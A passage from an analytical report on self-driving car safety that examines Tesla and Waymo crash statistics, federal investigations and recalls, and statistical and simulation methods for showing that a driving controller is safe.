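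Tesla compares the 5.3 million miles with 660,000 for the average US driver, an eightfold advantage. It derives that average from federal mileage and collision data, but counts its own collisions from data sent by its cars. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Koopman concludes that Tesla's claims don't stand up to scrutiny, noting that the average American car is more than 12 years old.

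Manually driven Teslas with modern safety features are a better comparison. They have a major collision about every 2.2 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). Compared with these cars, FSD's advantage in miles between major collisions falls from about eight times to 2.4 times.

Part of the remaining difference comes from road type. In 2025, 63% of FSD's North American miles were on highways, compared with 46% for manually driven Teslas with the same safety features. Tesla's dossier reports results separately by road type, and the reduction in major collisions is smaller on more local streets.

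| Road type | FSD miles, 2025 | Major collisions compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial roads | 201 million | −69% |
| Urban collector roads | 423 million | −50% |
| Local streets | 82 million | −40% |

The system and its driver together therefore have the smallest advantage on the streets most like those in simulated urban tests. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If owners drive themselves in heavy rain or around roadworks, those miles and any crashes are counted as manual driving.

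The European figures show how much the mix of roads can matter. EVwire reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres with FSD and 627 in 1,295.7 million kilometres of manual driving, an advantage of 4.1 times. The calculation can be repeated with manual drivers on FSD's mix of roads:

$$65.5\times\frac{137}{578.1}+36.6\times\frac{490}{717.6}\approx 40.5$$

Here 65.5 and 36.6 are the millions of kilometres FSD drove on highways and on other roads, and the fractions are the manual collision rates on each. Manual drivers would have had about 40 collisions over the same distances, 3.4 times as many as FSD's 12. Because 12 is a small count, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9 to 6.5.

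NHTSA's files allow a rough check on Tesla's crash count for North America. Motorhead found 950 crashes in the files from January to September 2026 in which an airbag deployed and a Tesla driver assistance system was in use. Early in the year, owners were driving more than 20 million miles a day with FSD. At that pace, they would have driven about 5.5 billion miles in nine months, or 5.7 million miles per airbag crash. The 950 crashes may include some that involved Tesla's older Autopilot, and daily mileage has probably grown. Still, the result suggests that Tesla isn't leaving out most of its serious crashes.

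Motorhead also reports that these crashes grew faster than the miles driven, and cites more city driving as a reason. However, by the newsletter's figures, 44% of the airbag crashes happened off the highway, and 42% of the miles were driven there, according to Tesla's reports. Because these shares are so close, a shift towards city streets would hardly change the overall crash rate, unless Autopilot crashes are inflating the highway count.

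### Humans in the loop

For a supervised system, let $\lambda$ be the rate at which it would crash if left alone, $m$ the share of those crashes that a human prevents, and $\tau$ the rate of crashes the human causes by intervening. Then

$$\text{observed crash rate}=\lambda(1-m)+\tau$$

Suppose $\tau$ is negligible and drivers prevent 99% of major collisions. If there is one collision per 5.3 million miles with a driver supervising, the system alone would have one every 53,000 miles. If drivers prevent only half, it would have one every 2.65 million. The crash record doesn't show what share drivers prevent, because Tesla doesn't publish how many takeovers prevented a crash.

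The share $m$ may also change over time. IIHS warns that supervising an automated system is monotonous, that attention fades, and that many drivers trust such systems too much. Improving the network could therefore make the driver less watchful, and the combined rate might barely change. Takeovers also make crashes harder to attribute. If a driver grabs the wheel two seconds before an impact, whether the crash is attributed to the system or the human depends on how long after a takeover the company still counts the system as engaged.

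The same formula applies to robotaxis with a safety monitor. If Tesla's monitors prevented half the crashes, the cars would have crashed about every 29,000 miles without them, instead of every 57,000. Removing the monitors might then have doubled the crash rate. The later figures show no such increase, so either the monitors prevented few crashes, or Tesla improved the software or chose easier routes for the driverless cars.

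Remote operators can also cause crashes. Waymo's remote staff advise the car, but Tesla's can steer and brake it. In five of the 43 robotaxi crashes, a remote operator was driving, and in four of those the car had already stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. It is unfair to blame the network for these collisions, but leaving them out hides the fact that it needed human help. Three of the five happened after Tesla began removing monitors. If all three are among the 24 driverless crashes, the other 21 amount to one crash per 95,000 miles. Motorhead found no description of remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

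For months, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could make this distinction. Tesla had asked the regulator to black out parts of its reports as confidential business information, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, and the first two remote-driving crashes became public only when the blacked-out text did. In two of the five reports, Tesla hadn't listed a remote operator in the driver field, so even an unredacted table would not have shown that one was involved. Federal records on the supervised system still withhold much of what happened, according to *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

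A company can also narrow a crash count by how it defines the collisions it includes. Tesla reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles of European testing by its engineers, but Tesla itself decides which collisions fit that description. Changes of method cause similar problems over time. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey questions a claim of 85% fewer crashes that relies on a revised Tesla method.

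### From a fleet to a type of controller

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its complete system, on the streets and in the conditions the company chose, injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers did. Injury rates are similar across its five cities, so the result doesn't depend on one easy location. But Waymo mapped all five in advance, so the record isn't evidence about unmapped streets.

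The record also combines years of software versions. Between March and June 2026, the fleet drove another 50.7 million miles and had about 25 more injury crashes, or roughly 0.5 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to March. Chance could explain the drop, and later corrections to the data might change it. I see no sign that the newest software is worse, but one bad update could do a lot of harm before it showed up in an average over 271 million miles.

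These crash rates don't separate the network's contribution to safety from that of the equipment and staff around it. In simulation, researchers can switch off one safety layer and count the extra collisions, but fleet totals don't allow that comparison. The published rate would be the same whether or not Waymo's LiDAR or remote staff prevented most of the crashes its networks would otherwise cause. Separating the contributions would require records of how often each safeguard overrode the network and what would have happened otherwise.

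In about 2 million driverless miles, Tesla's robotaxis, which use a camera-based end-to-end system with remote drivers in reserve, had a reported crash roughly every 83,000 miles. Most of these crashes apparently caused no injuries. These figures apply only to Tesla's own cars, not to end-to-end control in general. Tesla and Waymo also differ in sensors, maps, remote operation, cities and years of experience, so a gap between their crash rates can't be attributed to Tesla's use of an end-to-end network.

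## What crash investigations and recalls have found

Fleet crash rates don't show why a particular car crashed. The best public explanations come from two US agencies. NHTSA investigates possible safety defects and can order recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause of selected accidents and makes recommendations it can't enforce. Both rely heavily on data that only the manufacturer holds.

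### From an allegation to a recall

A case can begin with very little evidence. In September 2026, a petitioner sent NHTSA links to three videos and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. The agency opened a file solely to decide whether to grant the petition, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to a more detailed engineering analysis. During both stages, the fault is only an alleged defect. When a manufacturer files a recall report, it acknowledges the defect. For software defects, manufacturers often file the report after every car has the update. If NHTSA doubts that the fix worked, it can open a recall query.

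Investigators may not even know whether a system was driving. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, though the car's logs could show whether it was. Hill and Parkinson describe three fatal crashes in which federal filings report Autopilot or FSD as engaged, but engagement alone doesn't establish what caused the crashes.

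Five cases have enough documentation to follow in detail.

| Case | Latest stage on record |
|---|---|
| Tesla's FSD in glare, fog and dust | Alleged defect, engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Tesla's FSD at red lights and in wrong lanes | Alleged defect, preliminary evaluation since October 2025 |
| Waymo cars hitting chains and gates | Recall in May 2025, all cars updated |
| Waymo cars passing stopped school buses | Recall in December 2025, query into the fix since November 2026 |
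| Waymo car hitting a child in Santa Monica | NHTSA and NTSB investigations since January 2026 |

### Glare, fog and dust

In November 2023, a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The crash prompted the investigation described in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, and the next day it began developing an update to its degradation detection system, which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 with four crashes and had identified nine by March 2026.

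In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes identified from Tesla's answers, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These preliminary findings point to two perception failures, since the system missed both the obstacle and its own impaired view. A supervised car relies on the driver to take over when the system fails, and a warning just before impact leaves too little time to do so.

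Tesla judged that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that its count is incomplete, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for crashes.

The main driving network may not be responsible for all of this. The investigation covers every version of FSD, and Tesla began giving customers an end-to-end version only in early 2024, so the fatal crash probably involved older software with a separate planner. The warnings also appear to come from separate components. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training data for two of them, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and how often they missed a hazard or raised a false alarm.

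In the same letter, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed one warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The agency also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, and radar can often detect a vehicle through fog that obscures a camera's view. The letter doesn't give the document's conclusions, and NHTSA has not established that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Tesla's answers were due in August 2026.

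### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened a separate investigation of FSD in October 2025, covering 58 incidents that involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes six crash reports in which a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and then collided with other vehicles. In at least some incidents, the car had first stopped completely. In other reports, FSD allegedly turned into oncoming lanes or went straight from a turn-only lane.

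When a car stops at a red light and then sets off, the network may have mistaken another lane's green light for its own, or it may have moved because the cars beside it did, which would be a shortcut like those found in simulation. Some drivers alleged that the car's display showed the wrong signal, which suggests that the network misread the light in those cases. The public file doesn't establish why the car moved in any of the crashes.

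Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there, but NHTSA doesn't describe what Tesla did. If Tesla retrained the network, cars might also behave better elsewhere, but a map correction or local rule would help only in Joppa.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. It doesn't appear to have upgraded or closed the investigation since. If accurate, the reports show that the failures can happen, but not how common they are. Drivers don't report every mistake, several reports may describe the same event, and Tesla hasn't published how many red lights FSD obeyed.

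### Chains, floods and construction zones

Waymo's recall reports show how faults can arise in detection, prediction and response. Because the reports describe these as separate functions, they aren't direct evidence about a purely end-to-end controller.

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had at least 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded, and marks the cause as not reported. The public can't tell which function failed in each collision, though Waymo's engineers probably could.

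Waymo installed improved software between November 7 and December 26, 2024, and claims that it made such collisions much less likely. The last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11, and the report doesn't give that car's software version.

The failure is clearer in a later recall. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed for flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, then drove on. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected that the water might be impassable, so the failure was in its choice of action rather than its perception. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, but it was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

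Restrictions imposed after one failure don't always prevent similar ones. In six incidents in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones on Phoenix freeways. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began resuming freeway service on June 25.

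### An update that made cars pass school buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025, Waymo widely deployed software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that this software treated some cars waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking it. Those cars drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The error arose in the prediction, so the cars could have perceived the bus correctly.

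NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a bus, close to students who were getting off. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo identified the fault that month and updated every car between November 5 and 17. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

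The faulty prediction doesn't explain every incident. Atlanta schools counted nine violations from May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), so some may have happened before the September update. In Austin, Waymo received at least four more violations after the fix (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

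A later incident had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's mistake. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked the worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", although the signals were active, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these preliminary findings from the NTSB, which also found that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The findings don't explain why the software was unsure about the signals.

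In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the fix had worked. A majority of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. That doesn't mean the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo completed the update, and roughly 40 school weeks passed between then and the query. If all the earlier incidents fell within those nine weeks and 60% of the total came after the fix, the weekly rate would have fallen by

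$$1-\frac{60/40}{40/9}\approx 66\%$$

But if 95% came after the fix, the weekly rate would have more than quadrupled. The public can't tell which is closer to the truth because the filing conceals the total count, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

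### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. She had minor injuries. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it described her as running from behind a double-parked SUV. Land Line reports that the NTSB later examined video and found that she had gotten out of the last of five cars queuing at an intersection and crossed in front of that car.

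Waymo says its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. If that is accurate, perception worked, and the main question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly beside a queue near a school. With the same braking over the same distance, a car would have stopped before reaching her from any speed up to

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 15.9\text{ mph}$$

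This assumes constant braking, and the child's movement could have changed the outcome. Still, a slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision.

Waymo's model predicts that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to a company statement quoted by Blad. But the model puts the human in the same situation, so it tests the driver's reaction speed and provides little evidence about whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars should behave near schools, including whether they obey speed limits. Neither agency appears to have established a cause or a defect so far.

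### Finding the fault inside a single network

Waymo could trace the school-bus fault to its prediction method because its software makes predictions that engineers can inspect. In a single network, a misread traffic light, a wrong forecast and a poor choice can all produce the same unsafe path. Zhang and colleagues corrected one intermediate value in a modular system to see what changed, but engineers can't simply do that in a single network.

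Logs can still answer many questions. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash in its traffic-violation investigation, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should cover the following:

- whether FSD was engaged, and when the car stopped or set off
- which signals and lane markings the system perceived, and whether it was right
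- whether its perception conflicted with the map
- the path it planned and what it showed the driver
- its warnings, the driver's attention, and any steering or pedal input

Speeds, warnings and pedal inputs are straightforward measurements, but the record of what the system perceived is harder to interpret. If the log shows a correctly detected red light and a plan to drive through it, a modular system probably made a planning error. An end-to-end controller like TransFuser doesn't compute its path from its detections, so the part of the network that produced the path may never have registered the red light.

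Engineers can learn more from replay. They run the same software version on the recorded sensor data, including enough earlier frames to restore the network's memory, and check that it produces the same plan. Then they change one thing at a time, such as removing a neighbouring car from the images. If the new plan keeps the car stopped at the red light, the neighbouring car's movement probably triggered the original plan to go. Gao and colleagues used a similar method in simulation when they corrected heading errors in failed turns.

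This test has limits. Once the new plan departs from what the car did, the recorded images no longer show what the car would see, so engineers have to reconstruct the scene. Edited images may also look unnatural, and the network may react to the editing. Outside investigators usually can't run the test without the manufacturer's software and raw data.

### Checking that a fix hasn't caused another fault

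Retraining changes weights that the network uses in many situations, so teaching it to wait at one kind of traffic light can also change how it merges. In the *CLEAR* experiment, reinforcement learning made the controller better at giving way but worse at obeying traffic signs. Software with separate functions can have the same problem. In Waymo's school-bus fault, a change in prediction altered how an existing feature behaved.

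An average failure rate can hide these trade-offs. Suppose an old version fails 50 of 1,000 test scenarios and a new one fails 40. The update may have fixed ten scenarios and broken none, or fixed 45 and broken 35. A developer who wants to show that an update is an improvement therefore has to run both versions on the same scenarios and count the new failures separately:

1. Reproduce the original failure with the old software. If the old version passes the test, a pass by the new one proves nothing about the fix.
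2. Test the new version on similar situations that the developers kept out of training, such as other intersections with the same layout.
3. Run both versions on a large, fixed set of situations that the old one handled well, and investigate every new failure.
4. Release the update gradually and watch for both the old fault and new ones.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of this evidence in the visibility investigation. It asked how Tesla defines "regressions" (things that get worse after an update), how versions compare, and whether Tesla's efforts to reduce unnecessary braking caused the system to miss more real hazards.

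Even a careful comparison covers only the situations in the test set. Waymo reported that its school-bus fix passed validation before release, but its cars continued to drive past stopped school buses in Austin afterward.

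## How many miles or simulated tests would show that a controller is safe

A controller can pass every test its developers run and still have a fault that kills someone once every 50 million miles. Developers can measure the death rate directly by driving on public roads and counting deaths, but this takes so many miles that they also rely on simulated drives. Simulated drives are evidence about crash rates only if the simulator matches reality in the ways that affect crashes.

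### Miles without a death

Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The chance that a fleet drives $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. A clean record shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$ once that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$e^{-rn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

There were 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). At that rate the rule gives 272 million miles, almost exactly the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by mid-2026. In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) got 275 million from the 2013 rate of 1.09. They warned that human driving might keep getting safer, since the rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994.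 However, the 2025 rate was almost the same as the 2013 rate.

Using a different recent fatality rate doesn't change the required mileage much. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2024 rate at 1.19, which would require 252 million miles. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99, which would require 303 million. First quarters can be safer than the full year, though. In 2014 the first-quarter rate was also 0.99, but the full-year rate was 1.08, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives an estimate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026.

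The rule applies only if nobody dies. After one death, the fleet needs 431 million miles to support the same claim, and after two, 572 million. The national rate is a slightly strict benchmark because, like the national crash count, it counts each event once rather than once per vehicle involved.

A confidence level of 95% means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would produce such a clean record one time in 20, not that the cars have a 95% chance of being safer than human drivers. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who reworked RAND's problem with colleagues objects that the calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. Everyone who builds such a car takes precautions, and these give some confidence in its safety before it drives at all.

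Suppose a fleet has either half or twice the human death rate, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who was 50% confident in the lower rate beforehand should now be 84% confident. A starting confidence of 90% should rise to 98%, and one of 10% should rise to only 37%. Good engineering evidence can therefore replace a lot of driving, but the conclusion is only as sound as the reasons for the starting confidence.

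### Detecting a 20% improvement

A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would still expect 2.4 deaths in 272 million miles. Its chance of a clean record over that distance is only 9%, so the zero-event rule would usually fail to recognise the improvement. Let $\lambda_0$ be the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the fleet's true rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance as

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

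Here $z_{1-\alpha}=1.645$ for 95% confidence, and $z_{1-\beta}=0.842$ for 80% power, which is the chance that the test detects a real improvement. At the current US rate, $\lambda_0$ is 1.10 and $\lambda_1$ is 0.88 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet needs to drive 11.2 billion miles. With 50% power, it needs 4.9 billion, but the test would miss the improvement half the time.

The table compares the current figures for deaths with those in the RAND study. All of them use 95% confidence.

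| What the fleet has to show | Deaths, 2025 rate | Deaths, RAND | Reported injuries, RAND | Reported crashes, RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is at most the human rate, with no events | 272 million miles | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.7 billion | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| It is safer than human drivers, if truly 20% safer (80% power) | 11.2 billion | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

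Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 mph, would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Waymo's fleet would take about 55 years at its mid-2026 pace of roughly 200 million miles a year. Tesla owners using FSD would cover the distance in under two years, but with a human supervising every mile.

Larger improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. The formula gives 1.1 billion miles for a fleet with half the human death rate and 176 million for one with a fifth of it. Both figures are too low, because the formula uses a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only above about 30 events. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 1.8 billion and 570 million miles. For the 20% improvement it gives about 13 billion, so the approximation causes little error there.

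The required distance also depends on the claim being tested. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether a fleet is not much worse than human drivers. If regulators accepted a death rate up to 20% above the human rate, and the fleet was actually 20% safer than human drivers, the same formula would give 2.8 billion miles instead of 11.2 billion.

### Why injuries give an answer sooner

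Human drivers injure about 70 people for every one they kill, so a test based on injuries needs about a seventieth of the distance of one based on deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes for this reason in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply to the RAND study. Seat belts and airbags, which driverless cars will still have, keep most crashes from killing anyone. He estimated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each without a crash would be enough to show a crash rate no worse than a human's.

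But the human benchmark is less certain for minor events because many go unreported. Kalra and Paddock use 0.77 injured people per million miles on all US roads, while Waymo uses 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the city streets it serves. At Waymo's benchmark, the zero-event rule requires only 0.8 million miles.

Fewer injuries also don't guarantee fewer deaths. If a controller caused 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, but each injury was five times as likely to be fatal, it would kill as many people as they do. This could happen if it avoided almost all low-speed bumps but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian at 45 mph in the dark. Waymo's record so far suggests the opposite pattern, but it includes few serious crashes. Measuring how deadly a controller's crashes are requires observing some deaths, and deaths are so rare that this takes a very large number of miles.

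### A new version or a new city

All these calculations assume a constant rate, but developers keep changing the software. If Waymo released a new version every month, each would drive about 17 million miles before being replaced. A version with twice the death rate of human drivers would have a 69% chance of killing no one that month. If Waymo's injury crashes doubled, from about 11 a month to about 23, the increase would probably be noticeable, but only after the extra crashes had happened.

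Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence if engineers can put a limit on how much the update could have changed the death rate. Suppose a fleet has driven 272 million miles without a death, and there is good reason to think that the update at most doubled the death rate. The record then shows that the new version's rate is below 2.2 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with below 1.1 for the old version. It is hard to justify the factor of two for a retrained neural network, given the side effects described above.

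*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies, reports that late in development, engineers shrink networks to run on a car's computer, for example by storing numbers less precisely or removing connections. They then repeat the simulated tests, because the smaller network may drive differently from the one they tested.

The same software encounters hazards at different rates in different cities. If a controller crashes in one of every 1,000 encounters with a tram, driving in a city without trams won't reveal that fault. Evidence from one city applies best to situations that both cities share, and only if engineers know how common each situation is in the new city.

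### Making rare dangers common

Most road miles contain nothing dangerous, so a simulator can save a great deal of time by staging dangerous moments more often. The resulting crash rate doesn't apply to real roads, as with the CARLA benchmarks. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, makes the same point about predefined scenarios. Importance sampling corrects the crash rate by weighting each simulated crash.

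Let $x$ describe everything the other road users do in one test drive. $P(x)$ is the probability of that drive in real traffic, and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. As *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* applies the method to driving, the estimated chance of a crash per drive is

$$\hat P(\text{crash})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i),\qquad x_i\sim q$$

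where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the car crashes in drive $i$ and 0 otherwise. A crash in a situation that the test makes 1,000 times too common counts as a thousandth of a crash.

For example, suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one real drive in 10,000, and the developers stage this in 5,000 of 10,000 tests.

| | Dangerous cut-in | Ordinary drive |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real drives | 0.01% | 99.99% |
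| Share of test drives | 50% | 50% |
| Test drives | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 0 |
| Weight of each crash | 0.0002 | about 2 |

The raw crash rate is 100 in 10,000 drives, or 1%. Weighting each crash by 0.0002 gives a rate of $100\times0.0002/10{,}000$, or one crash in 500,000 drives. With 100 crashes, chance alone would shift this estimate by about 20% either way. Without oversampling, the developers would have needed 50 million drives to see 100 crashes.

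By the zero-event rule, the example's 5,000 ordinary drives without a crash show only that the controller crashes in fewer than about one in 1,700 such drives. If it crashed in one of every 100,000 ordinary drives, the tests would probably include no such crash, and the estimate would be about six times too low. If the tests did include one, its weight of 2 would raise the estimate about a hundredfold.

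Leaving a hazard out of the tests causes a worse error. Suppose one real drive in 100,000 includes a flooded road, and the controller crashes on half of those drives. The true rate is then about one crash in 143,000 drives, but if the simulator has no floods, the estimate stays near one in 500,000. Running more tests narrows the margin of error without correcting the estimate. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if every situation that can cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the tests.

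### Simulated drivers who attack on purpose

Choosing how to oversample is difficult when many vehicles each make a decision every moment. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make that choice (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). The simulated drivers behave as people do in recorded traffic, except that at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability the network sets. The system records both this probability and the natural one so that it can weight any crash that follows.

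Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of making a car crash as often as possible, because almost nothing in normal traffic affects whether a crash happens. Training worked after Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments, 99.3% of all time steps, from the training data. In the full method, the network is rewarded for making the weighted estimate more precise, not for causing as many crashes as possible.

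Their basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway.

| | Natural simulated traffic | Trained adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Drives run | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Raw crashes per drive | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Drives needed for an estimate within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 on average |

After weighting, the adversarial traffic gave about the same crash rate as the natural traffic, with about 2,100 times fewer drives. The natural rate comes from only about 37 crashes, so chance could shift it by roughly a third, and the comparison could miss a moderate bias. At a simulated German roundabout, the number of drives fell by a similar factor, from 8.9 million to 3,760.

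The method can mislead, as it did in an unsuccessful variant where Feng and colleagues had the network being trained also select its own training drives. Crashes became more common during training, but the weighted estimate came out too low. Someone watching only the number of crashes would have thought the test was becoming more effective.

The researchers also drove a real Lincoln sedan on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. A computer simulated other cars around it, and the Lincoln's driving software, the open-source system Autoware, reacted to them as if they were real. Across all their experiments, the researchers report needing 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer tests. The road and the Lincoln's motion were real, but tests with virtual cars can't show whether its sensors would have detected real ones.

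"Unbiased" in this study means that the result agrees, on average, with natural traffic in the same simulator. The method is thousands of times faster, but its crash rate will still be wrong if the simulated people drive unrealistically.

### Is the simulated traffic realistic?

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* compares simulated traffic with traffic at a real roundabout. The simulation had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres and the real roundabout had 1.21. The types and severity of crashes also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. This is good evidence about how human drivers behave around each other at one roundabout, but it doesn't show how they would react to a driverless car that hesitates or brakes for no visible reason.

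When simulated crash types occur in the wrong proportions, engineers can adjust how often simulated drivers make each kind of mistake. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) does this by assuming that crashes caused by a mistake rise in proportion to how often drivers make it. That is reasonable for crashes with a single cause, but if a crash requires one driver to run a light while another is distracted, doubling the rate of both mistakes quadruples the crashes. Matching the number of crashes of each type also doesn't prove that they unfold realistically.

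The choice of which dangers to oversample also assumes that the controller fails in the same situations as human drivers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier paper on the same method, ranks each manoeuvre by how often people make it multiplied by how likely it is to cause a crash. It estimates that likelihood using a model of human driving in place of the controller under test. But learned controllers can fail where people wouldn't, for example at a construction site with no cones. The test would then rarely include the situations in which the controller is weakest, and its estimate would converge slowly.

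*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, which selects 118 test cases from recordings of 55,920 ordinary driving segments and 90 crashes. The method chooses both rare and common situations, and weights them so that together they resemble everyday driving. A set this small is cheap enough to recreate on a test track.

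The selection leaves out single-vehicle conflicts. Qian and colleagues explain that the radar recordings lack the necessary data when no other vehicle is moving nearby, and that automated systems mitigate or avoid the human errors that mostly cause such crashes. But learned controllers often left the road on ordinary turns in the simulators rebuilt from real drives, and no weighting of the 118 cases can account for that hazard. The selection also compares cases only by vehicle motion and radar measurements, so it treats two cases with the same motion as equivalent even if one takes place in blinding sun. They may be very different tests for a controller that drives from camera images.

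With so few cases, passing all 118 would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.5% per case, even if they were an ordinary random sample.

### The same driver in simulation and in reality

A more direct check is to run the same driving system in simulation and on a real car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small indoor robot car and a simulated copy of it. They tested an end-to-end network trained on real camera images and a modular program that found obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. Besides full simulation, they tried mixed reality, in which the car physically drives across a floor while a computer adds virtual objects to its sensor data.

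| Track | Driver | Failed in simulation | Failed in mixed reality | Failed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar room, obstacles at a turn | End-to-end | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
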